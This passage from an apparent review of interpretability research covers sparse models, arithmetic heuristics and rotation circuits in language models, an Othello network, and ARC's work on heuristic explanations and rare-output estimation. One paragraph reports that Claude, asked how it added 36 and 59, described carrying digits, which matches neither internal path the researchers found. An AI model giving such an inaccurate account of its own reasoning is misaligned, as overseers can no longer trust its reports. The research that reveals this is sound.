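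Another circuit closes nested lists. It estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list should dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. Long lists did cause this mistake, both in their model and in ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a new mistake was a harder test of their explanation than accounting for behaviour they already knew about.

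For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think these models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems.

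Researchers have also begun to train sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with extra layers that translate between the two models' activations. In principle, this would let them study an existing model through the sparse one. But the sparse model, like a transcoder, is a substitute for the original and may reach the same output in a different way.

### Whether the parts still need labels

The losses used in parameter decomposition don't refer to human concepts, so researchers can find the parts without labelling them. But to describe the parts, they mostly rely on texts. Bushnaq and colleagues gave a language model up to 30 passages on which a subcomponent mattered, along with statistics about nearby tokens, and asked it for a label of about eight words. When the researchers ignored cases of very low importance, the subcomponents did about as well as ordinary transcoder latents on an automated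 test of whether such passages have something in common.

These labels can be useful. One subcomponent was active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". The researchers changed its output direction to favour the letter "o", and the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. But they had picked an easy case, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects.

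In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked how many single weights have a short description. They removed one weight at a time, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write rules for recognising such places in a text. They tested each rule by putting the weight back either only where the rule applied or only where it didn't. A rule passed if the first recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, the second recovered no more than 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

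About 15% of the nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models reliably passed on new text. In a pair of models trained on simple stories, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the ordinary one. In Pythia-70m, another ordinary model, 0.4% passed. Sparse training helps a lot, but most of the nonzero weights in these sparse models still have no short description of this kind. Some may have a function that no rule about the text could capture, like the loop counter in Smith's example. Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters and doesn't explain what the weight does.

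The weights can sometimes show what a part does when example texts don't help. In the four-layer model, one subcomponent helps compute the queries in an attention layer and matters at 97% of tokens. Another helps compute the keys and matters at nearly all of them. A list of passages where either one matters would include almost everything, so it would suggest no label. But Bushnaq and colleagues calculated from the weights how strongly the two interact at different distances between tokens, and found that the interaction is strongest when the tokens are close together. When the researchers removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had been paying much attention to them. The pair makes the model attend to recent tokens, and does so across several heads, including the one researchers would normally have called the previous-token head.

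This fits Braun and colleagues' remark that parameter components are better understood as "steps in the neural network's algorithm" than as representations of the input. But knowing a step's exact weights doesn't always make clear what it does. One subcomponent in the same attention layer seems to switch on after some opening mark and stay on until a closing one, but the researchers could not work out which marks. They can measure how strongly it influences later parts of the network on a particular text, but they can't yet explain in general how the subcomponents combine in later layers.

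## When is a part a heuristic, and how can it be judged?

Many parts of a network help on some inputs and mislead on others. One neuron in Llama 3 8B becomes active when the model completes a subtraction whose answer is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. This helps with "226 − 68 =", whose answer is 158, though the neuron's effect is too broad to pick out 158 by itself. A component like this is a heuristic, meaning that it has a condition that triggers it, an effect on later computation, and a range of inputs on which the effect helps.

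The induction head also fits this description. When a word repeats, the head raises the probability of whatever followed it earlier, which helps as long as the text continues as it did before. The massive activations on LLaMA's attention sinks fit less well. They have a function, but they are nearly the same for every text, so there is no particular set of texts on which they are right.

Whether an effect helps depends on a standard, such as the correct answer to a sum or the training loss. The component doesn't have to stand for anything, and a model may follow the rules of subtraction only tacitly, through many heuristics that each cover part of the task. (A heuristic explanation is something else: a researcher's estimate of what a network does, not a rule inside it.)

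### Heuristics as the unit of interpretation

A 2024 proposal called for interpretability researchers to look for heuristics instead of features. It defined a heuristic as a simple, local and interpretable function that a network learns from its training data, such as "if the text mentions Michael Jordan, add 'basketball player'". Each layer would contain many heuristics, whose results later layers would use, and features would matter only as the heuristics' inputs and outputs. Combined latents, like the one for "red circle" in Smith's example, would then be a problem for someone who wants a list of the model's concepts, but not for someone who knows what later layers do with them. The proposal included a guess that a single output might involve between a thousand and a million heuristics, and a hope that language models could help sort through them.

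The author admitted that some versions of the hypothesis can't be false, because anyone can break a computation into simple functions if they may use as many as they like. A "bag of heuristics" is therefore compatible with every possible network. The author argued that the hypothesis is falsifiable if it also claims that people would understand the pieces. A critic answered that this claim doesn't follow from the rest of the hypothesis, since a computer is hard to understand even though the logic gates it is made of are easy to understand. The critic wanted limits that experiments could test, for example that each heuristic depends on fewer than five earlier ones, or that it passes on no more than 30 bits of information.

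The author replied that nobody would need to understand so many heuristics at once, that a bag of them would at least be easier to understand than the original network, and that tighter limits should wait for more experiments. This is reasonable as a research plan, but the hypothesis then predicts very little. If heuristics are interpretable by definition, a component that nobody can interpret isn't a heuristic and doesn't count against the hypothesis. The idea is easier to test on a single task, where researchers can sort components into types and measure how much of the model's accuracy depends on them.

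### Heuristics for arithmetic

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models do arithmetic: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used short prompts like "226 − 68 =" in which every number was a single token. They replaced the activations of each attention head and MLP layer, one at a time, with its activations on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much this lowered the probability of the right answer and raised the probability of the other prompt's answer. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads carried information about the numbers and the operation to the final token, where MLP layers in the second half of the network produced the answer.

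The researchers repeated the test on single neurons and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the model to calculate correctly. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation mattered only for that operation.

Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. Ignoring rescaling and the work of later layers, these neurons together contribute

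$$s_r(x) = \sum_n a_n(x)\,v_{n,r}$$

to the score of answer $r$ on prompt $x$. Here $a_n(x)$ is the activation of neuron $n$, and $v_{n,r}$ is how strongly that neuron favours $r$. No single neuron has to favour only the right answer, as long as the right answer gets the largest total.

Nikankin and colleagues sorted the neurons by plotting how active each one was for every pair of numbers. Some were active when the answer fell within a range, some when it left a certain remainder, and others when the first number was even. The researchers turned such patterns into a list of rules. They counted a neuron as following a rule if the prompts that activated it most overlapped enough with the prompts the rule covers, using a threshold of 0.6. This classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. The researchers could not identify a pattern in the rest. Some neurons could match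 a rule by luck because there were many ranges and remainders to try, so the ablations are better evidence than the sorting.

Removing all the neurons that followed one rule lowered accuracy on the prompts that rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other prompts fell less. In a second experiment, the researchers identified the rules that should apply to each prompt and removed the neurons that best matched them. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons that followed other rules. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 well-chosen neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

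They also compared 50 prompts that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more neurons had rules covering the wrong prompts, although they had suspected the opposite. The neurons' total contribution towards the right answer differed slightly between the two groups. Some neurons stay inactive on prompts that their rule covers, and others contribute only weakly to the right answer. Counting the heuristics that cover an input is therefore a poor way to predict whether the model will get it right.

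*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examined whether such neurons keep their type when the same problem is written in symbols, words or code. In three small Llama 3 models, they mostly did, though less often for division. This suggests that most of the rules depend on the numbers rather than on how they are written.

### Addition as rotation

Small networks that learn only addition can use something much closer to an algorithm. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied transformers trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. In their task, numbers wrapped around at 113 instead of 12.

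The network turns each number into a rotation around a circle, then combines the two rotations. If $\omega = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$, it uses identities such as

$$\cos \omega(a+b) = \cos \omega a \cos \omega b - \sin \omega a \sin \omega b$$

to find the angle for the sum, and then gives each possible answer $c$ a score of

$$\cos \omega(a+b-c)$$

This is largest when $c$ is correct, but only slightly. With $k=1$, the right answer scores 1 and its two neighbours score 0.998. Adding the scores for $k=5$ widens the gap between the right answer and its neighbours from about 0.002 to 0.04, because the closest rivals for $k=5$ are 45 places away rather than adjacent. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Nanda and colleagues' transformers combined three to eight such frequencies.

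Ablations confirmed that the networks relied on these frequencies. The networks first memorised their training examples, then gradually built the rotation method alongside the memorised answers, and only later removed those answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the removal mattered because the memorised answers interfered with the general rotation method.

*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found the same method in a recurrent network, a type that processes its input one step at a time. Different training settings can still lead a network to learn a different circuit for the same task. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) verified the entire workings of a transformer that does ordinary multi-digit addition. But a network trained only to add uses its neurons for nothing else, so it may be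 much tidier than a language model.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for rotation in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using sums of two numbers below 100. They found that they could describe the models' activations for a number $a$ with one straight line and four circles:

$$a, \quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100$$

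The circle with $T=10$ repeats every ten numbers, so it tracks the last digit, while the line and the largest circle track rough size. A line and a circle together make a helix. When the researchers patched this nine-part description of a number into GPT-J, it raised the right answer's score by 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they patched in the original activations.

In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two numbers to the final token, MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn that into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the middle layers use the same identities as the small networks, but couldn't isolate this step. They have therefore shown its input and output, but not that the model gets from one to the other by rotation.

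### Do the accounts conflict?

Nikankin and colleagues concluded that language models add without a robust algorithm, while Kantamneni and Tegmark studied nearly the same models and concluded that they use one. Much of this difference comes from how the two groups describe the same neurons. Nikankin and colleagues would describe a neuron that is active when a sum ends in 5 as following a remainder rule, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it as responding to a position on the $T=10$ circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark wrote formulas made of such circles for the most important 1% of GPT-J's neurons. Replacing the neurons' real inputs with the formulas' values preserved roughly 75% of the performance.

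An algorithm can also look like a bag of heuristics if all its steps run at once, as a reader pointed out in the discussion of *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 report on a network that plays a board game. A simple program might use a loop to check the squares of a board one after another. On hardware that checks every square at the same time, there is no loop, only many local checks. The reader suggested asking whether a short description could generate all the rules. For example, "6 and 9 give 5" is one of a hundred rules about last digits, all of which follow from "add the digits and drop the tens". A collection of ranges with arbitrary limits has no such summary. By this standard, a model's arithmetic could be algorithmic in one part and a bag of heuristics in another.

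Some disagreement remains. The helix for the sum explained less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model probably uses modified methods. They note that Nikankin and colleagues found neurons in Llama 3 8B with patterns unlike those in GPT-J. In GPT-J itself, the helix did worse than a standard statistical summary of the same size at multiplying by 1.5 and dividing by 5. The evidence for rotation is therefore strongest for addition in GPT-J, while the heuristics cover more models and operations but describe them less exactly.

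A model might also use both heuristics and exact computation. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) studies a different task and finds that rules about numbers and rules about units describe models' behaviour. If someone asks whether 900 grams or 2 kilograms is heavier, for example, a rule about numbers favours 900 grams and a rule about units favours 2 kilograms. The paper notes that its methods can't rule out exact computation, which may coexist with such rules in one model.

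### Working out 36 + 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku combines rough and exact steps to add 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the answer, and another finds its last digit. In a simplified version, the first path narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, and the second to numbers ending in 5, so only 95 fits both. Neither path is enough alone, but together they leave a single answer because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5.

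If this explanation is right, a faulty range should cause errors of exactly ten, or a multiple of ten, while a faulty last digit should cause smaller errors. Suppose the correct range is 88 to 97 and the correct answer is 95. If the range is too low by ten, it runs from 78 to 87, and the answer becomes 85. A much smaller shift can produce the same error, because a range from 85 to 94 also includes 85 and excludes 95. If the range is right but the last digit is wrong, the answer is some other number between 88 and 97.

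Kantamneni and Tegmark's results for GPT-J look like faulty ranges. Of the model's wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were exactly ten too low and 27.9% were exactly ten too high. The low answers don't seem to come from forgetting to carry the one, which would also give 85 instead of 95, because they weren't especially common when the last digits add up to ten or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the errors to the final step, where the scores for possible answers tend to rise and fall with a period of ten. The numbers ten above and ten below the right answer therefore also score highly, and a general tilt towards smaller numbers makes the lower one more likely. In terms of the simplified case, GPT-J gets the last digit right but doesn't separate 85 from 95 strongly enough.

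Anthropic's researchers tested the two paths in Claude by reversing the activity of particular latents. When they reversed the latents for a first number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which is about the right size but has the wrong last digit. When asked how it had worked out the sum, Claude said that it had added the ones, carried the one and added the tens, which does not describe either path.

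### Heuristics in an Othello network

The board game in the 2024 report is Othello, and the network is the small language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reviews strong evidence that this model keeps track of the board. Linear probes on its activations can classify each square as empty, occupied by the player about to move, or occupied by the opponent. When researchers change this information, the model outputs moves that are legal on the altered board.

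The model seems to work out the board with many local rules. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* describes one that marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's when someone plays on square A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule is wrong if B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move, but later layers correct the mistake.

Other neurons detect patterns of discs that make a move legal. The researchers scored them with two standard measures:

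$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{active and pattern present}}{\text{active}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{active and pattern present}}{\text{pattern present}}$$

A neuron with low precision gives many false alarms, and one with low recall misses many cases. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and equals 1 only if both are perfect. For 75.2% of the 1,036 relevant patterns, a neuron in one of three middle layers detected either that pattern alone or a group of similar patterns that included it, with an F1 score above 0.99.

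A neuron can detect a pattern almost perfectly and still have little effect. When the researchers removed these neurons from layers 3 to 6, the probability of the matching move fell by only 1.5% on average. Removing them from the last layer raised it by 15%, so neurons that accurately detect a legal move were making that move less likely. This seems harmful if the neurons are judged by whether they help the model play legal moves. The training games consisted of random legal moves, so the best prediction spreads the probability evenly over all of them, and the researchers suggest that this is why the last layer lowers the probability of some legal moves. If so, the same neurons are helpful when judged by the training loss.

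A network with this architecture may be unable to do better than a bag of heuristics. The obvious exact method updates the board after each move, which can take up to 60 sequential steps, but this network has only eight layers and can't feed an updated board back into the layers that compute the next one. Near the end of a game, the model appears to rely less on its representation of the board. Beckmann and Queloz report the hypothesis that simpler rules then take less computation to find the few remaining moves.

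### Judging a heuristic

To judge a heuristic, researchers need to know when it becomes active, how often it is right, which inputs it fails on, and whether other heuristics fail on the same inputs. They can find out much of this without saying what the component stands for.

Recording when a component is active requires only a set of texts, but they should be varied because a heuristic may be useful in tasks very different from the one that led researchers to it. One of the latents that helped Claude add 36 and 59 responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Anthropic's researchers found that it was also active in a list of academic references, just before the publication year of volume 36 of a journal. That year, 1995, is the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. Someone who had tested the latent only on written sums would have described its condition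 too narrowly.

To find out how often a heuristic is right, researchers can compare the model's loss on each text $x$ with and without the component:

$$\Delta(x) = L_{\text{without}}(x) - L_{\text{with}}(x)$$

The component helped if $\Delta(x)$ is positive. This test needs a standard of success but no label, whereas precision and recall need a named pattern to check the component against. The usual problems with ablation still apply.

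The size of $\Delta$ matters as well as its sign, because a few large improvements can outweigh many small harms, as with neuron 2378 in GPT-2 Small. Suppose a heuristic raises the loss by 0.05 on 95% of the texts where it is active and lowers it by 2 on the other 5%. Averaged over all these texts, it lowers the loss by about 0.05, so the network performs better with it even though it usually does harm.

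Past failures are easy to list, because they are the texts on which $\Delta$ is negative. Predicting new failures is harder, because a person has to work out what those texts have in common. They can do this without knowing what the component represents, for example by discovering that a neuron fails whenever a text is all in capital letters. If nobody can describe the failures, a classifier trained on them might still flag likely new ones, though it wouldn't explain why the heuristic fails.

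The same records show whether two heuristics go wrong together. If they fail on shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the texts, the share on which both fail is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1 p_2 + \text{Cov}(F_1, F_2)$$

where $F_1$ and $F_2$ are 1 when the heuristic fails and 0 otherwise. With failure rates of 10% each, both fail on 1% of texts if the failures are independent, but on 10% if they always coincide. In the second case, neither heuristic can ever make up for the other.

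The rotation method works well partly because a wrong answer that scores almost as high as the right one on one frequency usually scores much lower on another. In the simplified sum, a second range rule that gave 91 to 100 could similarly protect against an error in the first. But if both rules relied on the same estimate of 59, and that estimate came out as 49, both ranges would drop by ten and the model would answer 85 with more support than before. Researchers could check for a shared source by patching a different value into an earlier component and seeing which heuristics go wrong together.

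## Can a network's behaviour be explained without any concepts?

Researchers can predict a good deal about a network by recording when heuristics help and when they fail, without saying what any part of the network stands for. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, treats such a prediction as the explanation itself. On this view, explaining why a network is accurate means estimating its accuracy by reasoning from its weights instead of by testing it. The reasoning can be purely mathematical, so neither latent 14325 nor any other component needs a label.

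### Compact proofs

The strictest reasoning of this kind is a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to pick the largest of several numbers, then wrote several proofs that its accuracy could not be below a certain level.

The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* compares these proofs by their length and by how close the accuracy they guaranteed came to the true accuracy. The longest proof checked every possible input and gave the exact accuracy. The shortest stated only that the accuracy was at least 0%, which takes no work to prove. The proofs in between used facts about how the network operates to avoid checking every case. A proof that used more of the network's structure could guarantee a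 higher accuracy at the same length, or the same accuracy at a shorter length. A proof's length and its closeness to the true accuracy can therefore be used together to measure understanding without relying on labels.

But the guarantees became looser as the proofs became shorter, and ARC doesn't expect proofs to work for large networks. A proof has to allow for every way in which the parts might interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with the behaviour being explained. Suppose a network scores the right answer 2 points above the next-best one, and 1,000 incidental effects each raise or lower that lead by 0.01. If they all lowered it, they would lower it by 10, so the answer can't be guaranteed without checking their signs. If the signs are unrelated, the total effect is usually around $0.01 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 0.3$, which is too small to change the answer. With 10,000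 such effects, the worst case grows to 100, while the typical total grows to about 1.

### Heuristic explanations

ARC's alternative is to assume there is no further structure until someone points some out. Mathematicians already reason like this informally. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but a tenth is the best guess because there is no known reason for any digit to be more common than another. Similarly, someone could assume the 1,000 small effects are unrelated and estimate their total at about 0.3. If a colleague then discovered the effects all come from one neuron and share a sign, the estimate would rise to 10.

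ARC calls such an estimate, together with the reasoning behind it, a heuristic explanation. Interpretability researchers often rely on the same assumption without stating it. When they find weights that connect a neuron for small curves to a neuron for larger ones, they conclude that the first helps activate the second, without first proving that no other neuron cancels the effect.

While visiting ARC, Gabriel Wu wrote a heuristic explanation of the transformer that picks the largest number. It roughly followed one of the proofs, but approximated the error terms instead of assuming the worst about them. Its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the levels guaranteed by the proofs were.

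A heuristic explanation can be wrong even if every step in it is reasonable, because it may leave out structure that nobody has found. Anyone who relies on one needs some idea of how much structure is still missing.

### Surprise accounting

ARC measures this by asking how surprising a behaviour still is to someone who has the explanation. It counts surprise in bits. An event with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit and a certain event carries none. The total has two parts:

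$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

The first part counts the things in the explanation that could have been otherwise but happened to work out. Without it, an explanation could account for anything by adding enough special assumptions.

ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. Each half of the circuit combines the same eight inputs using AND, OR and NOT gates, and a final gate combines the outputs of the two halves. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all $2^8 = 256$ possible combinations of inputs.

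Someone with no explanation would expect TRUE half the time, so each of the 256 outputs carries one bit of surprise, for a total of 256 bits.

The first step is to notice that the final gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE unless both halves are FALSE. If the halves are unrelated, it outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so each output carries only $\log_2(1/0.75) \approx 0.415$ bits. Specifying the gate adds one bit, because it could equally have been an AND gate. The total falls to about 107 bits.

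The next observations concern how the two halves are related. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their outputs, the final gate gives TRUE with probability

$$1 - \frac{1+\rho}{4}$$

In the first layer, wherever one half of the network has a NOT gate, the other doesn't, and in later layers the two halves have NOT gates in the same places. Checking this takes 15 comparisons, which use 15 bits. For someone who knows nothing about the remaining gates, the correlation starts at −1 and halves at each of three layers, to −1/8. It halves because a pair of corresponding gates preserves the correlation if one is AND and the other is OR, and destroys it if they are the same. The probability of TRUE rises only to 0.78, so the benefit of the observation barely outweighs the 15 bits it uses.

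But the seven pairs of gates follow a pattern too. Wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. The correlation therefore stays at −1 throughout, so the two halves always disagree and one of them must be TRUE.

| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
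| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Only the last explanation is a proof, but the method measures surprise in the same way for all of them. It also shows when to stop looking: if the total surprise matches the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. Here the designer had chosen one half at random, made a negated copy of it and joined the two with an OR gate, so there was nothing more to find except by chance.

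By this standard, a lookup table can be a good explanation of a network that has memorised unrelated facts, as long as no other explanation has a lower total.

### Three tiny networks

A circuit that somebody designed is easier to explain than a network that learned from examples. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* presented a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC had spent the most time on a family of recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks read the numbers one at a time and update a few neurons after each:

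$$h_{t+1} = \max(0,\; W h_t + v\,x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the latest number, $h_t$ holds the neurons' activations, and $W$ and $v$ contain weights. Another matrix turns the final activations into a score for each position.

The smallest network has two neurons and 10 parameters. It reads two numbers, so the second-largest is just the smaller one. ARC's researchers wrote down weights by hand that do this perfectly. After reading $x_0$ and $x_1$, the neurons hold

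$$\max(0,\; x_1 - x_0) \quad\text{and}\quad \max(0,\; x_0 - x_1)$$

The score for the first position is the first neuron's value minus the second's, which equals $x_1 - x_0$. The score for the other position is $x_0 - x_1$, so the position of the smaller number always gets the higher score.

The trained network does nearly the same thing, but gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong. To explain its accuracy, the researchers divided the possible pairs of numbers into six regions. In each region, the difference between the scores is $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$ for some positive $a_0$ and $a_1$. In four of the regions, knowing which of $a_0$ and $a_1$ is larger is enough to prove that the answer is always right. In the other two, the answer is right only if $a_0$ and $a_1$ are almost equal, and they agree to about one part in 2,048. The network therefore fails only on a narrow range of pairs, and the size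 of that range gives the error rate of one in 13,000. Estimating the rate this precisely by testing would have taken tens of thousands of trials.

The explanation comes to about 40 bits: 14 for checking the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for the four easy regions, and 22 for the two close matches. ARC considers this a full understanding because training plausibly took about that much work, mostly to make the coefficients match.

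Checking regions one by one soon becomes impractical because their number grows exponentially with the length of the list. The next network has 32 parameters and is right 98.5% of the time. The researchers used approximate symmetries between its neurons to reduce the number of checks. Their estimates were roughly as efficient as testing on random lists, and they think they "more-or-less" understand the network.

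They did not get that far with the third network, which has 16 neurons and 432 parameters, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. They did identify what some of its neurons compute. Two of them together track the largest number so far. After the numbers 3, 1 and 5, for example, one holds about 3, the previous maximum, and the other holds about 2, the amount by which 5 exceeds it. Three more neurons compute similar quantities, though two of them leave one of the earlier numbers out of the maximum. The researchers used this idea to hand-build a 22-neuron network that is right 99% of the time.

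This is the kind of result that concept-based interpretation aims for, since a person can say what the neurons compute and use the idea to build something that works. But ARC doesn't count it as an adequate explanation. Most of the other 11 neurons have too many connections to describe this way, and the approximations in the description cause errors that nobody has accounted for. As a result, nobody could have used the description to predict that the network's accuracy was 95.3% rather than, say, 85%.

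The Alignment Research Center (ARC) challenged other researchers to find a method that estimates this network's accuracy as well as random testing does, with the same amount of computation. To rule out lucky guesses, the method must also work on average for slightly altered versions of the network. People who took up the challenge soon described more of the neurons. One found that four neurons closely follow a combination of the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. But these descriptions relied partly on watching the network run, whereas the challenge requires deriving the relevant correlations from the weights. In June 2026, ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* still described good estimates for trained networks as hard to obtain, "even for tiny models".

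### Competing with random sampling

Random testing sets a high standard because it works on any network. If someone runs a network on $N$ random inputs and averages the results, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by $N$. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures that reasoning from structure can always do at least as well. For a network $M$ with parameters $\theta$, there should be an explanation $\pi$ and a method $G$ that uses it, such that

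$$\big(G(\theta, \pi) - \mathbb{E}[M_\theta(x)]\big)^2 \le \frac{\text{Var}[M_\theta(x)]}{N}$$

where $G$ takes no longer than running the network about $N$ times, and $\pi$ is not much longer than the list of parameters. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. As written, it has a loophole, because $\pi$ could simply state the answer. The full version closes it by requiring accurate estimates, on average, for many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

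$G$ must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC hasn't defined formally. The main idea is that $G$ must never rely on untested cases resembling tested ones. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, and a first analysis suggests that its output averages 0. Someone then runs 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A pollster would conclude that the output is probably always 1. A mechanistic method would raise the estimate only to $100/2^{20}$, or about 0.0001, because the analysis gives no reason for the other inputs to behave like those 100. If the output really is always 1, ARC believes there is a short explanation of why, and $\pi$ has to supply it.

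ARC argues that this can match sampling because a difference too large to be luck must have a cause. Suppose a circuit with 100 inputs outputs TRUE 49% of the time, when a simple analysis predicts 50%. Two parts of the circuit might share an input, which the explanation can include. Or only ten of the inputs might matter, with TRUE happening to be slightly less common among their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then needs to identify the ten inputs, and the method can try all the combinations. In either case, random testing would have no advantage over someone who knew the structure.

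People don't have to understand $\pi$, because ARC expects an algorithm to read it. ARC also expects that $\pi$ could be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require explanations to be readable, so they would presumably not count $\pi$ as an explanation.

### Networks with random weights

So far, the clearest successes involve untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies MLPs with random weights and normally distributed inputs. The aim is to estimate a network's average output over these inputs, given its particular set of weights.

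For a single neuron, this takes one line of mathematics. If its input follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the neuron replaces negative values with zero, its average output is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,\sigma$$

Later layers are harder, because their inputs no longer exactly follow a normal distribution and the neurons are correlated. Wu and colleagues described each layer's activations by their cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure how far the activations depart from a normal distribution. The method starts with the cumulants of the inputs and approximates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, without running the network on any input.

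In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they started to do worse than sampling when the researchers tracked cumulants up to fourth order. Wu and colleagues proved, for a simpler type of neuron, that the method's advantage at a fixed depth grows in proportion to the network's width. But they don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling in very deep networks.

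A contest that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) launched in June 2026 made this weakness more apparent. Entrants could use any method to estimate the average output of random networks, and ARC strongly expected the best possible methods to avoid sampling entirely. In the first main phase, the networks had 32 layers, and according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best entries were mostly variations of sampling. For the second phase, the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep to give methods based on cumulants a better chance. These results don't refute the matching sampling principle, which says only that a good mechanistic method exists. The principle would be hard to refute, because there could always be a better method that nobody has found yet.

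Other results also concern problems with no learned parameters. In *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026) developed methods that compete with sampling on several of these problems, such as estimating the number of ways to satisfy a random logical formula.

ARC had hoped to replace the informal word "mechanistic" with an exact criterion. Its researchers conjectured that a mechanistic method can always do slightly better than sampling. Sampling's squared error falls in proportion to $1/N$, so its sum over all $N$ is infinite, because $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ grows without limit. A method whose squared error falls slightly faster can have a finite sum. If such a method always existed, AI systems could search for one without a definition of "mechanistic".

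On 4 December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to the conjecture, which they had worked on for about six months. They verified the counterexample with a computer-checked proof. Even if true, the conjecture would not have given them a full definition, because some refined forms of sampling pass the same test. They say the counterexample does not disprove the matching sampling principle and only slightly reduces their confidence in it. ARC therefore still has no formal test for whether an estimate counts as an explanation.

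Extending the method from random to trained networks will need more than extra computation. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the method works because departures from a normal distribution are small and the low-order ones matter most. Training can make particular high-order departures important, and there are far too many high-order departures to track them all. ARC plans to build the explanation during training, updating it after each step so that it records which departures to track.

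### Estimating the chance of rare outputs

ARC wants these estimates mainly for behaviour that is too rare to find by testing. If a model does something disastrous once in a billion conversations, a million tests will probably miss it, but it may still happen when millions of people use the model.

Knowing the structure could greatly reduce the number of trials needed to estimate the probability of a rare disaster. Suppose that a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is then $10^{-18}$, so sampling would need around $10^{18}$ trials to detect it. Someone who knew the three conditions could instead estimate the probability of each with about a million trials and multiply the results. But the conditions may not be independent. If one cause can produce all three, the true probability could be as high as one in a million.

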